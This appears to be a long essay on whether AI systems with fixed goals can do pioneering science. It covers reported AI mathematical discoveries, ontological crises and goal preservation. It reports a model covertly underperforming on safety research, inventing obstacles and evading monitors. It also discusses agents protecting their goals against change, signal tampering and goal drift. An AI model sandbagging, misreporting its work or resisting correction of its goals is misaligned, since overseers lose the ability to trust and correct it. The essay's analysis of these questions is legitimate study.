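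Citations can reflect fashion as easily as merit, and they can take a long time to arrive. A judge trained on citations in the biology of the 1880s would have learned to give papers like Mendel's on peas a low rating. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are imperfect for this reason, but point out that their judge also predicts reviewers' scores and online attention, which it was not trained to do. These also measure what people like, so predicting them doesn't show whether the judge can recognise good research or only predict opinion. Predictions of citations could also become self-fulfilling, as Khosrowi feared, if scientists start to follow them.

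Conformity can be useful because scientists have reasons for their preferences, and a newcomer who ignored them all would waste years on ideas that others had already tried. But the consensus is, almost by definition, least reliable about pioneering work.

How efficiently a model uses computing time is much harder to dismiss as a measure of conformity, because a model that finds a better way to train a program scores higher whether or not anyone approves of the method. But Jaffe and Sherburn could measure this only because they had already chosen the problem and defined success. The best of these measures therefore does not test the part of taste that critics of fixed-goal AI care about most.

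### Taste as a tool for any goal

Even if a model learned real taste and could predict which lines of research would succeed, it would not necessarily love science. Tong and colleagues rewarded their judge for correct predictions, and the reward did not depend on whether the judge cared about the papers.

Agents with different goals could use the same predictions to choose different research. For example, suppose a judge gives a study of rust-proof coatings a 20% chance of success and a study of mosquito genes a 50% chance. A paperclip maximizer might value success at 1 million paperclips for the coatings and 1,000 for the genes. It should study coatings, because it can expect 200,000 paperclips from them and only 500 from the genes. An AI that wants to save people from malaria might expect a successful coatings study to save nobody and a successful gene study to save 10,000 people. It should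 study the genes, for an expected 5,000 lives saved.

A paperclip maximizer could use predictions about which research will succeed, but it would have little use for predictions about what people will admire unless it needed funding or collaborators. It could train its own judge by the same method, replacing citations with a different measure, such as which of two old papers later led to a better way of making wire.

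But it would run into practical problems. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers with citation counts, but far fewer discoveries that anyone can trace to an improvement in wire. The benefits may take decades to appear. A judge's taste also may not transfer to a new science. When Tong and colleagues trained their larger judge only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields, including physics, raised it to 81.2%. Some of the learning therefore transferred, but most of the gain in physics required examples from physics, and there are no examples from a science that does not exist yet.

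Other evidence suggests that taste does not transfer easily. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it was unclear how far improvement on one such test would carry over to others. The creator thought models would be much stronger by now if improvement carried over easily.

The tests cannot rule out that these models also absorbed a love of research from the human writing they were trained on. But a critic who credits that love for the judge's accuracy would need to explain why rewarding correct predictions improved that accuracy so much.

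### Why good design is not enough

Models that now design better experiments than experts may take longer to get better at choosing problems, because choosing problems gives them far less feedback to learn from. The two skills overlap, since both involve predicting what research will show. But a model that designs experiments to raise a score can find out within hours whether it was right. It may take decades to find out whether a problem was a good choice, and usually nobody learns what would have come of the alternatives.

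The two studies that looked at both skills seem to contradict each other. Hall and Myers found that the models' designs were strong but their questions were weak. Zhong and colleagues found that models agreed with researchers about problems much more often than about approaches, and concluded that the main difficulty is getting from a problem to a concrete approach.

Part of the explanation is that problems are easier to match than approaches, which are more specific. Human papers also share problems far more often than approaches. Models can also raise the same problem as researchers without being able to tell which problems are important. Good research may also differ between the two fields. A good design in political science is often a clever application of a known method, such as a natural experiment, while in machine learning the approach is often itself the new idea. If so, both studies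 fit the pattern in TasteVal, where models were very good at combining known components but invented no new ones.

Scientists' use of ChatGPT suggests a similar division of labour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to it. The scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but when working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the question and asked ChatGPT to refine or assess it. This may show that they don't trust ChatGPT's taste, or only that they enjoy choosing their own questions.

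A direct test of problem choice would give a model and people the same goal and budget, let both decide what to study, and compare the results. Such a test would probably take years, and none of these studies attempted one.

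## What the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 show

The best-documented discoveries by AI are recent. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, resolved a fairly famous problem in mathematics, Paul Erdős's conjecture about the distances between points. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 further results at once in October.

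Whether the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 count for or against fixed-goal AI depends on who chose the problem, how far people steered the search, what was new in the answer, and who checked it. Developers trained the language models in broadly similar ways. They first trained each model to predict human writing, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for, among other things, correct answers and working code.

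### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. One way to state it uses the von Mangoldt sum, which adds the logarithm of *p* for every prime *p* up to some number *X*, and adds it again for each higher power of *p* up to *X*. The total is close to *X*, and the Riemann hypothesis is that the difference grows hardly any faster than √*X*, which is only a thousand when *X* is a million.

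On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He also steered much of the search. In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he was trying to combine two ideas from a much simpler problem and had guided Claude to the right setting for them when Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

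He gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity. The polynomial (*x* − 2)³, for instance, is zero three times over at *x* = 2, and differentiating it reveals the repetition because the derivative is zero there too. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in this way, so the new proof needed a substitute. Alpöge and Claude were considering a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links, which Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

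The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof. Several checking programs had accepted the steps, and other tools had confirmed that the theorem was the one Riemann proposed, so nobody needed good taste to tell that the proof was correct.

The proof's originality is harder to judge. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A proof that did either would be pioneering by almost any standard. But Williams notes that this one is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change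 Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, gave up after more than 250,000 pages, and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a model trained in this way can produce original ideas about a very hard problem, but much weaker evidence that it could have done so without a mathematician who had wanted to solve that problem for years.

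### The invariant subspace problem

People seem to have done less in the next case. When a globe spins, almost every point on it moves, but the axis stays where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller flat region (here a line) that a transformation never moves anything out of. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation has an invariant line. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles.

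On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude alone, giving a transformation that has no invariant subspace except the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude was working on the problem when it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. It read the construction on 5 November and had a proof nine days later.

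OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Its transformation *T* could have invariant subspaces, as long as none of them was also invariant under every other transformation that commutes with *T* (meaning that the order in which one applies the two makes no difference). OpenAI built *T* out of blocks and kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with *T*. A projection *P* onto a block leaves everything in the block alone and flattens everything else into it. So if *x* is in the block, *Px* = *x*, and therefore

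*Tx* = *TPx* = *PTx*.

*P* maps everything into the block, so the right-hand side lies there. *T* therefore never moves anything out of the block, which makes the block an invariant subspace. This did not matter for OpenAI's purposes, but it ruled out using the construction for the harder problem. Claude kept the idea of building with blocks but linked copies of the same block by small disturbances, so that no block was invariant.

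This looks like what good mathematicians do with one another's work. It also went against several experts. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that every transformation of Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, then withdrew their paper when someone found a gap. Per Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed the same thing in 2023. But Enflo had helped show in the 1980s that this is false in a broader class of spaces. Claude could not have settled the question by agreeing with the literature, which had precedents on both sides.

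Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the Lean version from scratch, as reported in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The Lean version passed three separate checking programs, and its formal theorem matched the original problem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also written a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

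In this case, the new idea is small enough to pick out, and it came from the model, while people supplied the question and most of the methods.

### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so it is harder to establish what an AI has found there. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

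*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Two groups looking for unusual enzymes may also have found the same ones independently, as has often happened in science.

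The significance of this case depends heavily on how much people guided the search. DNA databases contain an enormous number of odd sequences, almost none of them worth a biologist's time. If the agents noticed without help that this one was interesting, they did what Polanyi thought only a sense of beauty could do. But if someone told them which features to look for, they did a fast and thorough search with human taste built into the instructions. Until we know which happened, and what the enzymes are for, the case provides little evidence about whether an AI can pick out what matters.

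### A result nobody had asked for

The closest documented case of an AI choosing its own question also involves the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, three months before the proof, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Claude made progress on a related problem but did not prove the hypothesis.

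The Riemann zeta function is a function whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one particular line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. It did so by combining two lines of existing research, and by putting zeros on the line and zeros off it into a single calculation, where they contribute positive and negative quantities respectively. It could then use an inequality about totals. A simple inequality of this kind says that if some numbers have a positive sum, then

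how many of them are positive ≥ (their sum)² / (the sum of their squares).

If ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares also add up to 8, at least 64/8 = 8 of the numbers must be positive.

Claude had its copies look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and search 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could verify. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the work significant progress on a related problem but stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof.

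Simon would have recognized this as finding gold while picking wildflowers. Claude failed to reach its one objective but saw that something it had found on the way was valuable. However, mathematicians had been raising the 41.6% figure for decades, so anyone who had read the literature knew that a higher one would be welcome. Claude moved from one question people had already asked to another, which is far from opening a new line of research, as Mendel did when he began crossing pea plants.

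Most of Sumner's messages were variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and they seem to have helped. Researchers at Anthropic had a similar experience when they used Claude to look for weaknesses in two cryptographic methods, the digital signature scheme HAWK and a weaker version of the encryption method AES. Willison (2026) reproduces some of their prompts, including one in which a researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

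Polanyi thought that passion kept scientists working on problems that might have no solution. In these cases people supplied the persistence. The models may have lacked a passion that human discoverers have, or they may have lacked only an accurate belief about their chances of success. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical because its training had taught it that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. A paperclip maximizer that knew how capable it was, and how many paperclips depended on the answer, would not need encouragement to persist.

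### Deutsch's prediction

Deutsch predicted in 2019 that engineers who wanted a creative program would have to stop training it to meet a testable objective. Engineers have kept training models this way, for example through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models trained partly by this method have now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem.

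In the cryptography work, people also held the research target fixed. One prompt reads "no we don't want to change the targets", apparently because Claude had proposed different ones. We can't tell what would have happened if the researchers had let Claude change them. With the targets fixed, Claude still found new flaws in both methods, although on Deutsch's account a mind held to a preset objective should have been at a disadvantage.

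Deutsch could reply that a proof is not an explanation. He is interested in how people create new explanations, and nobody can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true in a way that another person could follow. This is a fair objection to a proof that takes 17 million lines of code, but not to the proof for the invariant subspace problem. That proof is five pages long, and a reader can see what made the earlier construction unsuitable for this problem and how the new one avoids it.

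He could also say that these problems are more like chess than they look. The rules are fixed, a computer can recognize a win, and someone else chose the game. Yudkowsky, who finds the Riemann proof alarming, says the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Williams suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. In the time it takes to train a model, no program can definitely test whether a question was worth asking.

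The record so far fits this reply. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem, the Navier-Stokes problem, Erdős's conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes.

But we should expect the record to look like this even if AI models were good at asking questions. A company that wants to show what its model can do will give it a famous problem, because everyone knows the problem is hard. A new question has no reputation, so if a model had in the summer of 2026 asked the modern equivalent of Mendel's question about peas, nobody would recognize its importance yet.

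Deutsch's prediction therefore looks wrong about solving problems, including problems that seemed to require new ideas. The part about choosing problems has not been properly tested. The August result is a small piece of evidence against it, since Claude had an objective and still recognized the value of something else. But the objective was an instruction in a prompt, not a final goal, so the result doesn't show whether an AI with a fixed final goal would do the same.

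### Values learned from people

A clear example of a fixed-goal mathematician would be something like the AI in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that, as Williams recalls, is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and responds by turning the solar system into computers. Such an AI's only goal would be to answer that one question. If it had found the proof, the argument about whether discovery needs a love of knowledge would be mostly settled.

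Claude differs from a paperclip maximizer. Nobody can say with confidence what its final goals are, or whether it has any. It learned from a vast amount of human writing, including the work of people who loved mathematics and explained what they found beautiful in it. It may have picked up their standards for a good argument, their sense of which approaches are worth trying, and even something like their wish to know. So a critic can accept that Claude made these discoveries but argue that it relied on values a paperclip maximizer would lack.

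If Claude borrowed only a record of which arguments mathematicians admire, it borrowed information that an AI with any goal could use. The critic needs the stronger claim that Claude cares about elegance or truth for its own sake, and that it would have done worse if it had merely known that pursuing them tends to lead to discoveries.

There is some reason to doubt this. GPT-4 had also learned from an enormous amount of scientists' writing, yet it was far worse at designing experiments than the models of 2026, so exposure to that writing, whatever values it carries, was evidently not enough. Much of the later improvement came with more reinforcement learning, which rewards results. But this comparison is far from decisive, because the newer models are also larger and better at learning from what they read, so they might have absorbed the values more fully.

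Removing the human influence would be difficult. Even a model trained only on formal proofs, with no prose about beauty or curiosity, would learn from theorems that people chose because they found them interesting. A better experiment would train copies of one model to have different final goals and give them all the same research to do. If the copies with knowledge as their final goal made more discoveries than equally well-informed copies with other goals, the critics would have evidence for their view.

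OpenAI found a rough version of this by accident. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI measured the effect with matched coding tasks that had different stated purposes.

| How OpenAI framed the work | Graded items completed |
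|---|---|
| Safety research | about 10% |
| Capabilities research | about 16% |

GPT-6 Astra completed over a third less when it thought the work was safety research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the task. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

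This is direct evidence that a model's values can affect how well it does research. The framing did not change what GPT-6 Astra was able to do. It had the skill to complete 16% of the items but apparently did not use it for some of the tasks. The result therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the critics' view that a researcher who does not believe in the work does it badly. A paperclip maximizer would have no such doubts about research that helped it make paperclips. It might well behave like GPT-6 Astra if people asked it to research something it did not want them to know, such as how to switch it off.

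The result makes poor performance harder to interpret, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. For example, a model that does badly at choosing safety research projects may lack taste or enthusiasm, and a score alone won't show which.

### Who made the discovery?

Anthropic listed Claude as the only author of the invariant subspace paper. According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, this was the first time an AI had authored a solution to the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge shares the credit. Whether an AI can be a discoverer depends partly on how we define the word, but some of the arguments depend on how the work was done.

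The simplest argument for crediting Claude is that we would credit a person who did the same thing. Mathematicians usually work on problems that others posed, with methods that others invented. Nobody thinks Riemann should get the credit for a proof found 167 years later just because he asked the question. If a graduate student had read OpenAI's October paper, seen how to change the construction and solved a famous problem nine days later, we would call it her discovery.

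One objection is that this hides how much people contributed, which was largely what the dispute over Navier-Stokes was about. *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) says nobody should forget Diego Córdoba, whose results on the problem had improved steadily for years, or his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. But this is an argument for sharing credit more fairly, and it applies just as well when a human mathematician finishes what others began.

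Another objection is that Claude is an instrument, and we credit Galileo with discovering Jupiter's moons, not his telescope. The comparison fits Claude less well than it fits a program that tries every case on its user's list, because a telescope doesn't suggest where to point it next. Claude suggested the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, and Alpöge says there were tens of moments like it.

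The objection that a discoverer has to stand behind the claim is harder to answer. When someone found the gap in their proof in 2013, Cowen and Gallardo withdrew it and promised not to announce anything else until other specialists had reviewed it. They had reputations to lose, and they acted well. If someone had found a gap in Claude's paper, Anthropic would have had to deal with it. The objection is close to Haugeland's idea that judgement requires having something at stake. Claude acted quite responsibly in August by searching for counterexamples and asking for a human expert. But that does not make it answerable to anyone, and it is hard to see what holding Claude to account would involve.

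Some would add that a discovery has to leave someone understanding more than before. Romero says that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. Claude may have understood the argument while working on it, or perhaps no single mind, human or artificial, has ever grasped all of it. If discovery requires understanding, the main discovery may still be to come, and Alpöge expects that mathematicians will soon simplify the proof a great deal.

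A fixed-goal AI's ability to get the same results does not depend on whether it receives credit or is called an instrument. The human contribution does matter, because an AI working alone would have to replace it. Much of that contribution is published, so a paperclip maximizer could read the same papers and the same list of unsolved problems as Claude, and work on whichever problems seemed likely to be useful. But it would not have the help of Alpöge, who knew where to look, and it would eventually need answers to questions that are not on anybody's list.

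## Whether open-ended inquiry would change an AI's goals

An AI that investigated questions nobody had asked before might discover that some things its goal mentioned don't exist. It would then be unclear what the AI should do next. Some critics think a fixed-goal AI in this position would have to give up either the science or the goal.

### Gillis's argument

William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that a paperclip maximizer could not become dangerous while keeping its goal of making paperclips. His argument relies on ontological crises, which occur when an agent's new theory of the world no longer contains the things that defined its goal.

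1. To improve itself fast enough to escape human control, an AI would have to do pioneering science, such as solving protein folding or working out how human minds function.
2. Pioneering science brings ontological crises.
3. Only a mind whose values can shift survives an ontological crisis.
4. So an AI that could escape human control would not have a fixed goal such as making paperclips.

If an AI did keep its goal of making paperclips, Gillis expects its growth to be "the sort of thing we can see and nuke", because the AI could not do the radical inquiry needed to understand us or exploit an unexpected discovery.

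Gillis argues for the third step from human psychology. A few people break down when their view of the world collapses, but most carry on. He thinks they can because nobody is a single, unified agent. Someone fetching coffee in the morning has slightly different priorities from the same person wandering around campus in the evening. When a person encounters a new theory, all these versions of them try to make sense of it, some do better than others, and the results merge. People also imagine how others see things and absorb parts of those perspectives. For example, a woman who helped her neighbours only for God's sake may lose her faith and find that she now cares about the neighbours themselves.

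This is a plausible account of how people cope, but it doesn't show that theirs is the only way. Gillis makes his conclusion conditional on this kind of mind being the only kind that can get through a crisis.

The second step is also too broad. An ontological crisis requires a discovery that changes the basic list of what exists, as quantum mechanics did, and much pioneering work doesn't do that. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not cast doubt on the existence of paperclips. AlphaFold's predictions, which come close to Gillis's own example of protein folding, didn't change anyone's view of what proteins are made of.

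Gillis accepts that an enormous variety of minds is possible, but objects that a possible mind may be unstable, or so rare that it hardly matters. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong would partly agree. His paper *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis only as a claim about which agents can exist, and does not try to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. So the thesis could still be true even if real AIs drifted away from their goals.

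The claim that no agent with the goal of making paperclips could do pioneering science is a strong one. Armstrong points out that a claim of this kind implies that even a designer with unlimited intelligence and time, who also wanted paperclips, could not design an efficient paperclip maximizer for the real world. Such a designer could presumably foresee that the AI's theories would change, and tell it what to do when they did. Whether such instructions could help depends on whether a goal can keep its meaning when translated from one theory to another.

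### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) tried to work out such a translation. He gives the example of an AI that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should tell whether it is succeeding.

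One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs, since the AI will keep receiving signals whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we usually want an AI to change the world, and an AI that cared only about a signal might tamper with the signal instead. But such an AI is a counterexample to Gillis's third step. Its goal could stay the same through repeated scientific revolutions, and it might well try to take control of the world to protect its signal.

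De Blanc proposes a general procedure for goals about the world and tests it on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

In the four-square corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end, so the original goal never had to specify which one mattered. In the five-square corridor, these are different squares. It seems obvious that the agent should now go to the new right end, though De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one square short.

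The procedure has four steps.

1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the chance of moving from any square to any other. A table *A* gives the chance of each observation on each square.
2. Look for a table *φ* that matches each new square with one or more old squares, and a table *φ*⁻¹ that goes the other way. They don't have to be exact opposites.
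3. Choose the pair of tables that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible. If the agent takes a new square, translates it into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up close to where the new model says it would. The observations should also match.
4. Give each new square the value of the old squares that it matches.

Let the subscript 0 stand for the old model and 1 for the new one. Then the third step minimizes

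Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹),

where *D* measures how far a translated prediction is from the real one. It uses the same formula as Bayesian surprise, added up over the squares. (The paper's own formula has an extra table in each of the last two terms, which seems to be a slip, because the tables would not fit together.)

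The first two columns below show the best match that de Blanc's program found. The third column applies that match to the agent's goal, and the fourth applies it to a different goal, that of standing on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
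| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The match is imperfect. A step right from new square 3 always leads to new square 4, but predicting through the old model gives this only a 36% chance. That mismatch alone adds about 1.5 bits to the total.

The agent that wanted to reach the right end still has a clear goal, because the right end looks the same in both models. For the agent that wanted old square 3, the middle square now half satisfies its goal. That is a reasonable compromise, but the old goal did not require it. A different procedure might have given the middle square no value, and the agent would then have behaved differently.

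De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions, whereas scientists build new instruments. Even in the corridor, the program settled on different answers from different starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. So the example shows that a rigid rule can carry a goal through a tiny crisis without the looseness Gillis thinks is necessary, but not that a similar rule would work for quantum mechanics.

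Gillis and de Blanc both think studying people might provide the answer. Gillis complains that AI researchers refuse to take inspiration from people, but de Blanc had already suggested learning how people reinterpret their values and using the same methods.

A goal defined in terms of an old scientific theory can often be carried over to a new one, because the new theory has to explain why the old one worked so well. For example, physicists found a definition of temperature that fits quantum theory and agrees with the old definition in ordinary conditions. A goal of making paperclips would also still make sense, since bent wire holds paper together under either theory.

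A goal that is clear in ordinary conditions can become unclear in extraordinary ones. Under the usual modern definition of temperature, some systems can have negative temperatures, and these are hotter than anything with a positive temperature. An AI with the goal of getting a temperature as low as possible could therefore succeed by creating one of these very hot systems, which its designers never meant. A paperclip maximizer would have a similar problem with size. No factory has ever needed to know exactly how small a piece of wire can be and still count as a paperclip, but an AI trying to make as many as possible would.

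### Tegmark's worry

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) thinks a better theory could make an AI's goal meaningless. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, but once it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people, it discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark fears the same could happen to a goal like maximizing the meaningfulness of human life.

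Suppose the AI is certain that souls do not exist. Then every action scores zero, so it has no reason to do anything, including looking for a better goal. But a good scientist is rarely that certain. Suppose instead that it gives souls a one in a million chance of existing, and can choose between a plan that would save 1,000 souls if they exist and one that would save 2,000. The expected numbers of souls saved are 0.001 and 0.002, so it should choose the second plan, just as it would have before the discovery. It could therefore do excellent physics while continuing to build churches to save souls.

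Armstrong notes that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving one of the basic rules of classical logic. An AI can therefore keep a fixed goal through an ontological crisis simply by refusing to change it. This would be strange behaviour, and a human who did it would seem mad, which may be part of why Gillis thinks minds have to change their goals in such a crisis.

Tegmark argues that, of the goals we could program today, only those stated in purely physical terms, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined. Even some of these may not be, since general relativity, for example, has no generally accepted definition of the total energy of an expanding universe.

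If he is right, though, this counts against Gillis's argument, because an AI that wanted to maximize the universe's computing capacity could do any amount of physics without changing its goal. Tegmark thinks a superintelligent AI with such a goal could get more of what it wanted by eliminating us.

Tegmark also worries that an AI might come to understand its goal too well. Evolution shaped us to pass on our genes, yet we use contraceptives even though we understand this. An AI that understood why it had its goal might likewise find the goal banal and look for a way around it. But passing on genes was never what people wanted. As Tegmark says, we are loyal to our own preferences, such as the desire for sex, and contraceptives serve those. The comparison is therefore a good reason to fear that training will give an AI different goals from the ones its designers intended, but a weaker reason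 to think that an AI would abandon the goals it has.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom argued that most agents would have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals, which he called goal-content integrity. If a paperclip maximizer stopped wanting paperclips, there would probably be fewer of them, so it should try to prevent that change in its goals.

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon relied on the same reasoning. If something led the AI to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would have to judge by its current goal, which means choosing whichever option would lead to more paperclips. That would usually be keeping its current goal.

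The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone might tell the AI that if it learned to enjoy discovery, it would be glad of the change. The AI could agree that its future self would never want to change back, and still refuse to change because it would then make fewer cubes.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever AI could not take a broader view and see that some other goal was better. Häggström replied that the goal of an AI that did so would never have been simply to maximize paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier.

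An agent that judges everything by its present goal can still have a reason to give that goal up. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximizer's code and demands that it change its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer should agree, because that leads to more paperclips.

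All of this assumes that the AI can count paperclips, but in an ontological crisis it may not know what to count. Suppose it is deciding between a strict reading of its goal, on which a paperclip must be able to hold two sheets of paper, and a loose one, on which any wire of the right shape counts, however small. It will make 100 large paperclips if it adopts the strict reading and a million microscopic ones if it adopts the loose one. The large ones count as 100 paperclips on either reading, while the microscopic ones count as a million on the loose reading and none on the strict one. The AI therefore can't choose a reading by asking which would lead to more paperclips, because the answer depends on which reading it uses to count them.

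The AI could treat this as uncertainty about what its goal means and give each reading some weight, but the goal does not specify the weights. Häggström concedes that his reply to Lindenfors is slightly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He is considering the possibility that there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but the circularity is just as serious if better physics can make a goal ambiguous.

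An AI that expected a crisis could prepare for it while its goal was still clear. De Blanc suggests translating the goal into many possible models of the world before turning the AI on. The AI could also leave fundamental physics to separate programs and use them only for predictions about wire.

The AI could also avoid the research altogether, which would partly vindicate Gillis, but it would have reason to do so only if the risk were large. Suppose a research programme would double the number of paperclips the AI makes, with a 1% chance of changing its goal so much that it makes none. With the research, it can expect to make 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 times as many paperclips as without it. It should avoid the research only if the chance of losing its goal is above 50%.

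### When a means becomes an end

Reinterpretation starts with what an AI discovers, but an AI's goals could also change because of the rewards that teach it to investigate. Engineers might reward an AI for exploring because this makes it a better researcher, just as exploring made the simulated bird better at finding worms, and the AI might come to want to explore for its own sake. Training can change a system without its permission, so even if a cube maximizer would refuse to adopt curiosity, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, its refusal would offer little protection.

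*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looks for early signs of this process, which it calls intrinsification. In the experiment, language models managed a simulated investment fund. Their instructions gave them the goal of keeping carbon emissions low, but told them to make money first. Once the fund had grown to a certain size, they were supposed to sell its polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones.

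Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no money-making phase. If a model put 80% of its available money into clean stocks in the run without that phase and 60% in the run with it, its drift score was 0.2. A separate score measured how many polluting stocks the model failed to sell.

All four models drifted more the longer they had spent making money. GPT-4o mini drifted a lot after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64, and only by failing to sell old stocks. When Arike and colleagues added emails and news stories that favoured profit, and asked each model at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong goal in a large majority of runs.

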